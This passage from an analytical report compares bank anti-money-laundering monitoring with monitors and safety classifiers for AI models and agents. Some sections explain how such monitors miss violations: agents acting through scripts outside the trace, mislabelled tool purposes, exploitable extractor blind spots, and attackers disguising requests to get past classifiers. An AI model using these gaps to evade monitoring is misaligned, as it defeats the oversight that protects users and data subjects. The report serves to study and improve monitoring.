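A missing record raises no alert, so the analysts' queue looks the same whether customers behaved well or their payments never reached the monitoring scenarios. The rest of the system keeps producing output. Commonwealth Bank sent AUSTRAC more than 19 million reports of all kinds from the start of the period covered by the case to the end of 2017, so 53,506 missing ones would hardly have changed the total. NatWest's system even raised ten alerts about Fowler Oldfield, and one of the rules the firm triggered most often was for large cheque deposits.

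A sudden fall in volume can reveal a broken feed, but only if there is an earlier level to compare it with. Commonwealth Bank had only 58 deposit machines when it introduced code 5000, six months after the first machines, so it had little basis for judging how many reports the machines should produce. Starling had a much clearer sign of a problem, because its system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. But the bank compiled no figures on alert volumes and had no record of ever testing the screening.

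TD's own documents made the gap harder to see. A 2017 assessment correctly recorded that the system did not monitor domestic ACH transfers. Later assessments listed ACH as covered because the system monitored some international transfers, a small part of the total, and nobody traced which transactions reached it. TD also told a regulator that existing scenarios covered Zelle, a service for payments between individuals. Some of those scenarios looked for at least $10,000 arriving within five business days. Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger those scenarios only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days.

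People with another source of information noticed some of the gaps. AUSTRAC found the gap at Commonwealth Bank in August 2015, when a suspicion report from the bank mentioned two large cash deposits for which AUSTRAC had no cash reports. At one NatWest cash centre, staff who handled Fowler Oldfield's banknotes noticed the volume, the many Scottish notes and a musty smell that suggested long storage. They could tell it was cash whatever the software recorded, and they reported what they noticed, but the bank's investigators failed to act.

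### Turning an agent's run into events

A bank payment begins as a structured record with an amount, a date and a code, but an AI agent's run is mostly text, which a developer has to turn into records before a rule can apply to it. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) built a monitor that does this for four duties in the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

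Software around the agent records each step as one of six kinds of event: a user's message, an agent's message, a tool call, a tool's result, a consent, or an erasure request. It then labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and the purposes it serves. An extractor identifies the data categories from the text, while the purposes come mainly from a policy file that assigns each tool to a purpose.

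Suppose a customer of an online shop tells the agent that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks it to sign her up. The agent tries to call the tool that sends marketing emails. The monitor labels the call as marketing that uses an email address, looks for an earlier consent event and finds none. Only the shop's own opt-in system can create such an event, so the customer's claim does not count as one. The monitor blocks the call and records it in an audit log.

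| Duty | Rule | What the monitor needs besides the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | An event that uses personal data for a purpose needs an earlier consent for that purpose, unless the purpose is exempt | Earlier events |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose of an event must be on the declared list | The policy file |
| Data minimisation | Every category of data in a tool call must be necessary for at least one of its purposes | The policy file |
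| Erasure | If event *i* is a person's erasure request, no later event *j* may disclose that person's identifier | Earlier events |

Kahani and colleagues describe all four duties as depending on what happened earlier in the dialogue, but in their formulas only the consent and erasure duties do. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot enforce those two because, for example, a marketing email is lawful only after an opt-in. The filter could enforce the other two if it had the policy file.

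The researchers tested the monitor on a shopping assistant, an airline agent, a medical-records agent and an agent that signs up new bank customers. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and were told not to refuse requests, so that the test would measure only the monitor. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke a violation and 100 legitimate ones.

Without a monitor, the shopping and banking agents broke the consent rule in every dialogue designed to make them do so. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, let through at least 98% of these violations. A simpler filter that blocked sensitive fields such as government ID numbers stopped 98% of ordinary requests to the banking agent, which needs those fields for identity checks. Given perfect labels, the trace monitor stopped every violation and blocked no legitimate dialogue. Kahani and colleagues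 acknowledge that it catches every violation under that condition because of how they built it.

The more informative test removed some data labels at random before the monitor received them. The table gives the share of violations that then got through, from the lowest to the highest of the four agents.

| Labels removed | Consent | Purpose limitation | Data minimisation | Erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
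| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% |

The consent rule weakens because it applies only to events that use personal data. If the extractor misses the email address in a marketing call, the call appears to need no consent. Extra labels cause false alarms. When the researchers added wrong labels at a rate of 10%, the monitor flagged up to 16% of legitimate dialogues.

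The zeros for purpose limitation are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers did not alter the purpose labels. Suppose a developer adds a new marketing tool and mistakenly assigns it to customer support, a labelling error like recording cash as cheques. In the shopping example, support is exempt from the consent rule and may use email addresses. An email to a customer who never opted in would then pass the checks on consent, purpose and data minimisation, unless the request itself mentioned marketing.

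Random errors are also easier for a monitor to handle than the errors in the bank cases. Kahani and colleagues call a 10% loss of labels realistic, but they used a simple pattern-matching extractor and did not measure how often a production extractor fails. Code 5000 hid about 95% of one kind of deposit for nearly three years. Similarly, an extractor that cannot read dates of birth in a certain format would miss them every time, and a user who discovered this could exploit it.

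The researchers also wrote the rules in three programming languages, and the versions agreed on every trace compared. This agreement is good evidence that the code expresses the intended rules, but it cannot reveal a wrong label, because all three versions received the same labelled events.

### Activity outside the monitor

Even perfect labels help only with events that the monitor records. If an agent can write and run a script, a monitor on its tool calls may record "run script" and miss three withdrawals that the script books. A customer can also request each withdrawal in a separate conversation. A monitor that keeps one trace per conversation could not total the withdrawals, much like a bank whose branches do not share records. The monitor would need to link events to the customer, which requires reliable identification.

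The company that developed the model may receive much less information than the company running the agent. Some developers offer business customers contracts under which they do not keep prompts and responses after processing them. A classifier can still score each message as it passes, but the developer cannot search old conversations for a pattern that became apparent only later. Gaps are also harder to repair, because the developer cannot recheck conversations it has deleted. By contrast, when Starling fixed its screening, it rechecked its 3.5 million active customers and got about 48,000 alerts to review.

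Developers also license models to cloud companies, which run them on their own servers and sell access. If the conversations stay with the cloud company, the developer depends on whatever monitoring that company does and shares. If a user divides a task between two clouds, there may be no company that can see the whole task.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it receives no data from the copies other people run. It can train a rule into the model before release, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove the rule, and can choose whether to install a guardrail. The developer also doesn't know how many copies are running, so it can't calculate what share of the model's use goes unmonitored, as TD could have done for its transactions.

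### Tests that reveal a gap

A seeded test case is an invented violation that testers send through the system to check whether it triggers an alert. It has to enter where real activity enters. If testers at Commonwealth Bank had given the reporting software a made-up record with code 5022, the software would have passed the test. A real test deposit of A$10,000 at one of the machines would probably have exposed the fault, because about 95% of such deposits went unreported.

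If a fault hides a share *g* of the relevant records, *n* randomly chosen test cases will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*. At Starling, *g* was almost 99%, so testing one random name from the sanctions list would very likely have revealed the fault. TD's wrong country codes affected only about 7% of international wires, so testers would have needed about 40 random wires for a 95% chance of finding an affected one. Random choice matters because a tester who picked a listed British resident for Starling's test would have received an alert and concluded that the screening worked.

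Comparing record counts requires no invented cases. Commonwealth Bank could have compared the number of large cash deposits its machines recorded with the number of cash reports it filed. For the agent that books withdrawals, the bank can compare the booking system's log with the event trace. A booking without a matching event means the agent has a route around the monitor. A developer whose model runs in another company's cloud could compare the usage it is paid for with the usage any monitor has checked.

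Counts alone would not have exposed NatWest's error, since every cash deposit arrived as one record, labelled as a cheque. The bank would have had to compare the cash its staff counted with the cash total in the monitoring system. Counts alone would also miss wrong labels on an agent's traces. To find them, a developer can have people label a random sample of traces and compare their labels with the extractor's, including for events in which the extractor found no personal data.

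Running two systems side by side can show how large a gap is. When TD prepared to replace its monitoring system, one internal presentation showed that the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff. Executives heard several such presentations from August 2023 to February 2024, but FinCEN says the bank started to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

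Kahani and colleagues keep known gaps visible by including four examples that their extractor gets wrong in their automated tests, marked as expected failures. A similar test at TD, using one domestic ACH transfer that should have raised an alert, would have contradicted every assessment that listed such transfers as covered.

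## Alert thresholds and false alarms

A test deposit can reach the right rule and still raise no alert if it falls short of the rule's thresholds. Banks choose most of these numbers themselves. A full scenario, as Redhead defines it, combines rules and thresholds with a customer segment, a group whose members the bank expects to behave alike. A scenario aimed at structured cash deposits might read as follows, with invented numbers:

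```
segment:  personal customers
count:    at least 3 cash deposits
amount:   each between $3,000 and $10,000
window:   within 15 days
total:    at least $20,000
```

The platform raises an alert only if a customer meets every condition. A nurse who deposits $7,000 on the 1st, 6th and 12th of the month meets them all, so her case goes into the analysts' queue. If she made the third deposit on the 20th instead, the platform would not raise an alert. Cafés deposit cash every week, so the bank might set the required total for them at $60,000.

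Suppose 20 of the bank's personal customers are launderers, and the bank tries three values for the total.

| Total that triggers an alert | Launderers caught | Launderers missed | Innocent customers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15,000 | 18 | 2 | 900 |
| $20,000 | 14 | 6 | 300 |
| $25,000 | 8 | 12 | 80 |

Raising the threshold from $15,000 to $20,000 saves analysts 600 unnecessary reviews but misses four more launderers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed launderer does compared with the effort of a review. Redhead found that banks in the United States tend to run many scenarios with wide settings, while Swiss banks' monitoring is far more targeted. One specialist told him that choosing the settings can feel like "a shot in the dark". Singapore's regulator found that many firms had no schedule for reviewing their settings, and an adviser regularly visited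 mid-sized firms that had kept the software's defaults.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

When banks quote a false-positive rate, they usually mean the false-alert share, which is the share of alerts that analysts dismiss. In statistics and most AI papers, "false-positive rate" means the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags. The false-alert share can be above 90% while the statistical rate is below 1%, because innocent cases vastly outnumber alerts.

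The base rate connects the two. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of violations that the monitor detects and *f* the false-positive rate. Among *N* cases, the monitor raises *N* × *b* × *d* true alerts and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false ones, so:

false-alert share = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bd*]

A monitor might screen a million cases, 100 of which are violations. If it detects 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.4% of the innocent cases, it raises 90 true alerts and about 4,000 false ones. About 98% of its 4,090 alerts are then false, even though it correctly clears 99.6% of the innocent cases.

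Catching more violations would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false. If the monitor caught all 100 violations, about 98% of its alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be true, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.4% to about 0.009%. If violations were ten times as common, 82% of the same monitor's alerts would be false.

Requiring several signals at once can reduce false alerts. Nair's *Base Rate Neglect in AML* gives an invented example of a bank with three detection scenarios, each of which catches 89% of shell companies and flags about 6% of ordinary customers. If one customer in 1,000 is a shell company, 1.5% of alerts from a single scenario are correct, compared with 78% of alerts that require all three. The text gives the bank's base rate as one in 100,000, but the calculation uses one in 1,000. At the lower rate, about 3% of alerts that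 require all three scenarios would be correct.

Requiring all three also cuts detection from 89% to 71%. The calculation assumes that the scenarios go off independently, which is unlikely for innocent customers. Someone who sells a house and buys another will probably trigger both the rule about changed behaviour and the one about money moving quickly through an account.

### Where the 90% to 95% figure comes from

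Writers on money laundering often state that 90% to 95% of bank alerts are false. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives that range as an average for most systems in use. In his survey of the evidence, Redhead more cautiously puts the range at about 70% to 95%, drawing on publications by the consultancies PwC (2010), Bain (2018), EY (2018) and McKinsey (2020). Most of his interviewees put the rate at 80% to 90% and said it had barely changed in decades.

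These are weak sources for a precise number. The consultancies advise banks on compliance, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, and the interviewees were estimating from experience. An alert also counts as false when an analyst dismisses it, whether or not the customer was innocent, so the figure depends on the quality of the review. A single average also hides large differences between business lines. In EY's survey, 14% of alerts in retail banking led to a suspicion report, compared with 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets.

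There is much better evidence that most alerts come to nothing, since the consultancies' lowest estimates and the interviews agree on it. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of cases referred by branch and other front-office staff lead to a report, compared with 2% to 10% of software alerts. Staff have usually checked for an innocent explanation before they refer a customer.

The statistical false-positive rate of bank software, meaning the share of innocent transactions it flags, is probably quite low. According to Redhead, fewer than 0.005% of monitored transactions lead to a report. If 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, then there are at most about 25 alerts per 10,000 transactions (0.25%). This estimate is crude because one alert can cover several transactions. Even so, a system with a "95% false-positive rate", meaning that 95% of its alerts don't lead to a report, may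 flag fewer than 1% of innocent transactions.

### Why banks cannot count missed cases

A real bank could not fill in the columns for caught and missed launderers in the table above, because it rarely finds out who was laundering money. Customers who lose money to fraud usually call the bank, and staff can confirm or rule out a match with a sanctions list. But launderers "don't leave a calling card", as one investigator told Redhead, and the police give banks too little feedback to make up for that.

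Checking a random sample of the cases that raised no alert would in principle reveal violations the monitor missed. In the worked example, ten violations remain among about 996,000 unflagged cases. Analysts would have to examine about 100,000 cases to find one on average, roughly 24 times as many as the monitor flagged, and they might not recognise it. Many banks instead review a sample of cases just below a threshold. This can show that the threshold is slightly too high, but it cannot find laundering that resembles none of the bank's scenarios.

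Banks have lopsided evidence about where to set alert thresholds. Each alert they dismiss gives them a reason to raise the threshold, but they have no record of the launderers who triggered no alert, which would give them a reason to lower it. Fear of penalties pushes banks toward lower thresholds, but it isn't evidence of where the threshold should be.

### Classifiers trained on a written policy

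AI developers can create the missing evidence by paying people to break the rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for classifiers that block help with weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a written policy that lists permitted and forbidden categories of content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids helping somebody acquire restricted ones. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers added paraphrases and translations. They then trained two classifiers on these examples and a pool of harmless text. One screens the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

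The researchers first favoured robustness so heavily that their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past it, and none of their reports contained reasonably full answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype resisted these attacks well, but few people would use a product that refused so many requests.

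For a second version, limited to chemical weapons, the researchers set three limits on false alarms in advance. They then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Banks can cap their alerts in the same way, but they can't compute the share of violations they catch.

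This version blocked 95% of attacks that used methods absent from its training, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. A version whose policy also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals increased more for people who asked about chemistry.

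These classifiers resemble bank monitoring systems when judged by the share of alerts that are false. With a false refusal rate of 0.38%, a million conversations would produce 3,800 unnecessary refusals. If 100 of the million were real attempts and the classifiers caught 95, about 98% of the refusals would be false. AI developers rarely report this share, partly because they don't know how many real attempts there are.

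A developer can also skip the training and give a general model the policy at run time, as Kholkar and Ahuja did with their prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in 2025, is built to take a developer's policy along with the text to be judged. Changing the rule then only requires editing the policy, whereas Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues compared those classifiers with three versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that received instructions at run time, including one with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary users and cost less to run. Current models would surely do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is little evidence of which approach is more accurate today. The cost advantage is more likely to last, because a small trained classifier avoids the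 expense of running a large model on the policy for each message.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the first pair of classifiers by disguising requests or answers so that neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a classifier that reads each reply together with the prompt. It let through fewer attacks but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

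They offset the extra computation by checking in two stages. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. Because the model has already calculated these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 also has a probe that reads every request and passes on what it flags.

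A first stage that only sends cases for further review can have a much lower threshold than one that refuses them. Out of a million queries, the probe would send 55,000 for a second look, and the system would refuse about 500. A bank's junior analysts do similar work when they close obvious false alarms, but each review takes staff time. In both arrangements, cases that the first stage clears get no second look, so that stage has to miss very little.

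Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In their table, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaches found | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
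| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is a very large saving. The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only one breach of the final system and a second would have doubled the measured breach rate. They may also have missed others. Experts outside the paid programme did find a general way past the two-stage system that has no probe, though it took them considerable effort.

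Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries. The first figure comes from the 2025 paper's sample and the second from a month of traffic a year later. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the first-generation design refused 0.073%, so the drop is closer to a third, and the two systems in between refused less than the final one. The 0.05% covers all refused queries, including any attempts to get help with weapons, although Anthropic describes it as the rate for harmless ones. It is impressively low as a ceiling on the false-positive rate, but the false-alert share can't be calculated from it. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million queries. If 100 of those were justified, the false-alert share would be 80%, and if five were, it would be 99%.

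### Wider rules and a safety margin

These low rates apply to a narrow policy about weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity and for most of biology and chemistry, where the same question may come from a researcher or an attacker. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm inconvenienced the user less than a refusal would have. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

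That figure is not comparable with the 0.05%, which is a rate per query. If each message had a 0.1% chance of setting off a classifier, about 5% of sessions with 50 messages would contain an intervention. A classifier has many more chances to make a mistake when an AI agent works for hours than in a short chat, so a rate per message can understate how disruptive a safeguard is for its users.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are likely benign. It calls this a "safety margin", because an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only low-risk material. After Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. A bank makes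 the same tradeoff between detection and false alarms when it lowers an alert threshold.

The size of the margin depends partly on what users can observe. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weak points, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic soon called hiding the safeguard the wrong trade-off and made it visible. Banks face less pressure to explain themselves because their suspicion reports are secret.

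Developers can also reduce false alarms by making the classifier better at separating harmless requests from dangerous ones, instead of just moving the threshold. For biology, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology interventions fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no rate of missed cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from better separation and how much from greater leniency.

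A change in the rule can also look like an improvement in the classifier. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Its more detailed passage describes about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and attributes part of the fall to a decision to let users search for software vulnerabilities. Those searches had been violations, so some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old rule.

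### Sorting users by risk

Banks already divide customers into segments, which lets them use what they know about each segment's base rate. Suppose 50,000 of the million cases in the worked example come from high-risk customers, and these contain 80 of the 100 violations. The table compares a single threshold with separate ones. With separate thresholds, the monitor detects 95% of violations in the high-risk group at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 75% in the low-risk group at a rate of 0.1%. All these rates are invented.

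| Group | Violations | One threshold: true / false alerts | Separate thresholds: true / false alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 80 | 72 / 200 | 76 / 500 |
| Low risk | 20 | 18 / 3,800 | 15 / 950 |
| Total | 100 | 90 / 4,000 | 91 / 1,450 |

Sorting customers by risk changes the totals only if the bank also sets a different threshold for each group. Alerts on high-risk customers are far more likely to be true, so the bank gains by setting a stricter threshold for them and a looser one for low-risk customers. In this example, false alerts fall by almost two thirds and the bank catches one more violation. But it misses more violations among low-risk customers, and a launderer who gets into that group benefits from the looser threshold. The method also depends on correct labels, which Commonwealth Bank lacked for the accounts whose type was blank.

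Anthropic offers one underlying model under separate access terms for different users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the public version sends many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same model with looser safeguards in those fields for vetted security and life-science users. A request for code that exploits a software flaw is much weaker evidence of bad intent when it comes from a penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their systems, than from an unknown account. Nearly every alert about such a tester would be false if the public threshold applied.

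The terms for security work, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, have three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Default user limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | None for organisations |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | 75 |
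| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Individuals prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. Testing firms need evidence such as accreditation, and Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden for everyone. Anthropic warns that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

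A bank uses customer segments mostly to adjust how closely it watches each customer, while these tiers also change what the user may do. Some of the reduction in false alarms therefore comes from changing the rules on use, as it did with Fable 5.1. As vetting moves legitimate testers to Mythos, attackers will make a larger share of the remaining requests for exploits on Fable, the public version. Fable's alerts will then become more accurate even if nobody changes the classifier.

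The vetted group's base rate of misuse stays low only while vetted users control their accounts. Someone who steals a tester's account gets looser safeguards and is presumed innocent. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor login and short-lived access keys, and normally keeps users' data for a time to check for misuse.

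## Reviewing alerts

Lowering a threshold adds no work for the software, but analysts have to spend time on each extra alert. In the earlier example with 20 launderers, lowering the threshold from $20,000 to $15,000 would raise the number of alerts from 314 to 918. A bank with enough staff for only 314 reviews can't use the lower threshold, even though it would catch four more launderers.

### What the analyst looks up and writes down

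When the nurse's three $7,000 deposits in twelve days trigger an alert, a first-line analyst starts with the bank's own records, including her past transactions and what she told the bank about her work. Under the FFIEC manual, banks should also give investigators access to outside sources, such as news searches and subscription databases. If none of this explains the cash, a second-line investigator looks more widely, for instance at the people who pay her and at anything the fraud department knows.

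The alert shows only that her deposits match a pattern, but whether they count as illegal structuring depends on her purpose. FinCEN and four other regulators state in joint guidance (FinCEN, 2025) that a bank does not have to file a SAR just because transactions are near $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a currency report. The amounts and dates of three deposits rarely give the bank that reason, so the analyst has to look for it elsewhere.

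If the bank files a report, it must include a narrative explaining why the activity is suspicious and keep the supporting documents for five years. Regulators have been less consistent about cases closed without a report. The FFIEC manual tells banks to record the specific reason for not filing. The 2025 guidance says this is neither required nor expected, and that a short statement is usually enough for banks that want a record. *New SAR guidance*, by Wipfli, a consultancy that advises banks, objects that regulators had ordered improvements to these records in numerous enforcement actions. Even a two-line note is useful, because without one, whoever reviews the next alert about the nurse has to start the same inquiry from the beginning.

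### Time and backlogs

The main figures on workload come from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for banks. Its survey of 19 members, *Getting to Effectiveness*, reports that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or about one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is rough because several alerts can lead to one report and some reports begin with a referral from staff. The banks employed over 14,000 people across all their anti-money-laundering work.

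Estimates of the time each report takes differ by a factor of ten. FinCEN's estimate is 1.98 hours, while Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives an average of 21.41 hours from a later survey by the same lobby. The larger figure includes time spent on alerts that led to no report, because each bank divided the annual hours of its SAR-related staff by the number of SARs it filed (Bank Policy Institute, 2024). If a report still took 25 alerts, 21.41 hours would come to about 51 minutes per alert. Analysts presumably close an obvious false alarm much faster and spend far longer on a second-line investigation.

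A backlog forms when alerts arrive faster than staff can close them. A team that can review 1,000 alerts a week but receives 1,100 will have 5,200 waiting after a year, and a new alert will then wait more than five weeks. The filing deadline does little to prevent this, because the 30 days start only when a reviewer finds the activity suspicious. The FFIEC manual recommends only that the review itself be completed in a reasonable period of time.

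Some of the review work comes from earlier reports. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time this turned into a supposed duty to re-examine every customer after filing a SAR. The 2025 guidance says banks have no such duty.

U.S. Bank, which had about 30 investigators and over $340 billion in assets in 2012, kept its queue short by limiting the number of alerts. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how the bank set its software to produce a certain number of alerts each month and capped alerts from the six scenarios that produced the most. Staff tested the caps by reviewing samples of cases just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, on average, half of the transactions they had sampled over the past year led to a SAR. That is more than ten times the yield of ordinary alerts in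 the 2017 survey. The bank kept the caps and stopped the testing five months later.

Another rule suppressed any new alert on an account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. When the bank later rechecked part of the period, it filed 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million of activity it had missed because of its limits.

Under the FFIEC's examination procedures, a bank should not tailor its volume of alerts *solely* to existing staff. This wording realistically allows staffing to be a factor, since every bank has a finite number of analysts and must limit how many alerts they review. U.S. Bank based its limit on headcount despite good evidence that the limit was in the wrong place.

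### Ranking alerts with machine learning

A bank can also try to spend the same hours on the alerts most likely to lead to a report. A model trained on past cases scores each new alert by that likelihood. The bank can then close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically or have staff start with the highest.

Few tests on real data are published because bank transactions are confidential. *A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (Jensen, 2024) provides a substitute of 20,000 artificial alerts based on data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank. One of the more detailed tests on a real bank's alerts comes from Feedzai, a company that sells monitoring software. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) used about half a million transfers that an unnamed bank's rules had flagged over roughly a year. The researchers trained their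 models on the oldest 60% of the data and tested them on the newest 30%, so the models had to predict later cases, as they would in use.

The baseline was the rule system alone, with analysts reviewing every alert. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts counted as suspicious, meaning they took part in a transaction the bank had reported. Eddin and colleagues set each model to remove 80% of the false alerts and measured the share of true alerts that remained. A model that used only each account's own history kept close to 80% of the true alerts. Adding the number of counterparties that each account and its neighbours had raised that share by 11.6 percentage points. The table applies these results to 10,000 alerts, 300 of them true.

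| Method | False alerts left to review | True cases kept | True cases lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 9,700 | 300 | 0 |
| Model with account history | 1,940 | about 240 | about 60 |
| Model with counterparties added | 1,940 | about 270 | about 30 |

The better model leaves analysts with less than a quarter of the work and loses about one true case in ten. About 88% of the remaining alerts are still false.

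If a model saves analysts time, a bank could lower its alert threshold to catch more launderers. In the example with 20 launderers, the $15,000 threshold produced 18 true alerts and 900 false ones. If a model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, analysts would review about 196 alerts and catch 16 launderers. At $20,000 without a model, they would review 314 and catch 14. This calculation assumes that the model works equally well on the extra alerts, which a bank would have to test.

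Ranking alerts cannot recover a case that raised no alert. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, therefore also trained their model on ordinary transactions from DNB, Norway's largest bank, along with alerts and reported cases. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the DNB model reduced manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Feedzai's results show a better trade-off between workload and missed cases, but the two studies used different data and had different tasks, so the figures don't show which method is better.

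Results from daily use are more modest. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed a European bank that tried two approaches to using one model. The bank's 70 to 100 scenarios still raised the alerts, and the model scored those from some of the simpler scenarios. Under the first approach, the bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. A dedicated team checked the closed alerts, but Gerlings and Constantiou do not report how many true cases the team found.

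In the second arrangement, investigators saw the model's rating of each alert (low, medium or high) and made the decision themselves. One said that knowing the rating "absolutely influences" how they would treat an alert. Gerlings and Constantiou warn that investigators may put less effort into alerts with a low rating. If they do, they will tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and human review will add less protection than the bank believes.

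Investigators and planners at that bank also wanted to know why an alert received its score. Analysts explain in a written comment why they closed an alert, but an auditor reviewing an automatically closed alert finds only a number. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that adds a written explanation to each alert about a possible money mule. During one month of live use with three analysts, the system found true cases that the existing rules had missed. The analysts said the explanations drew their attention to warning signs outside the payments that they might not normally monitor. A month is too short to show how many mules the system missed, and a persuasive explanation could sway an analyst at least as much as a score does.

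### Language models as first-line analysts

Language models can now attempt the whole review. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a worked example for programmers, has a model investigate one invented alert using read-only tools. The model proposes an assessment, ordinary code checks its important claims against exact calculations, and a qualified person makes the decision.

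The code would catch a wrong total, but errors of judgement may be a bigger problem. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports results from L1 AML Bench, which tested 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations. For 11 of the models, errors of judgement accounted for at least 70% of wrong decisions. These models could often identify the warning signs and still reach the wrong conclusion.

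To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and write an accurate, defensible record. Gemini 4 Argon did best with 43%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 37%. Across models, decisions matched those of human analysts 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. The average pass rate fell to 13% on complex cases with ten or more counterparties, and there were 24 cases, out of 79, that no model passed.

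The pass rate does not measure detection, because a model that correctly escalated a launderer but wrote a poor record failed the case. It therefore does not support Randall's conclusion that "at best, AI catches less than half". It is more worrying that eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless activity, because a missed escalation ends the review, while an unnecessary one takes up some of a second-line investigator's time.

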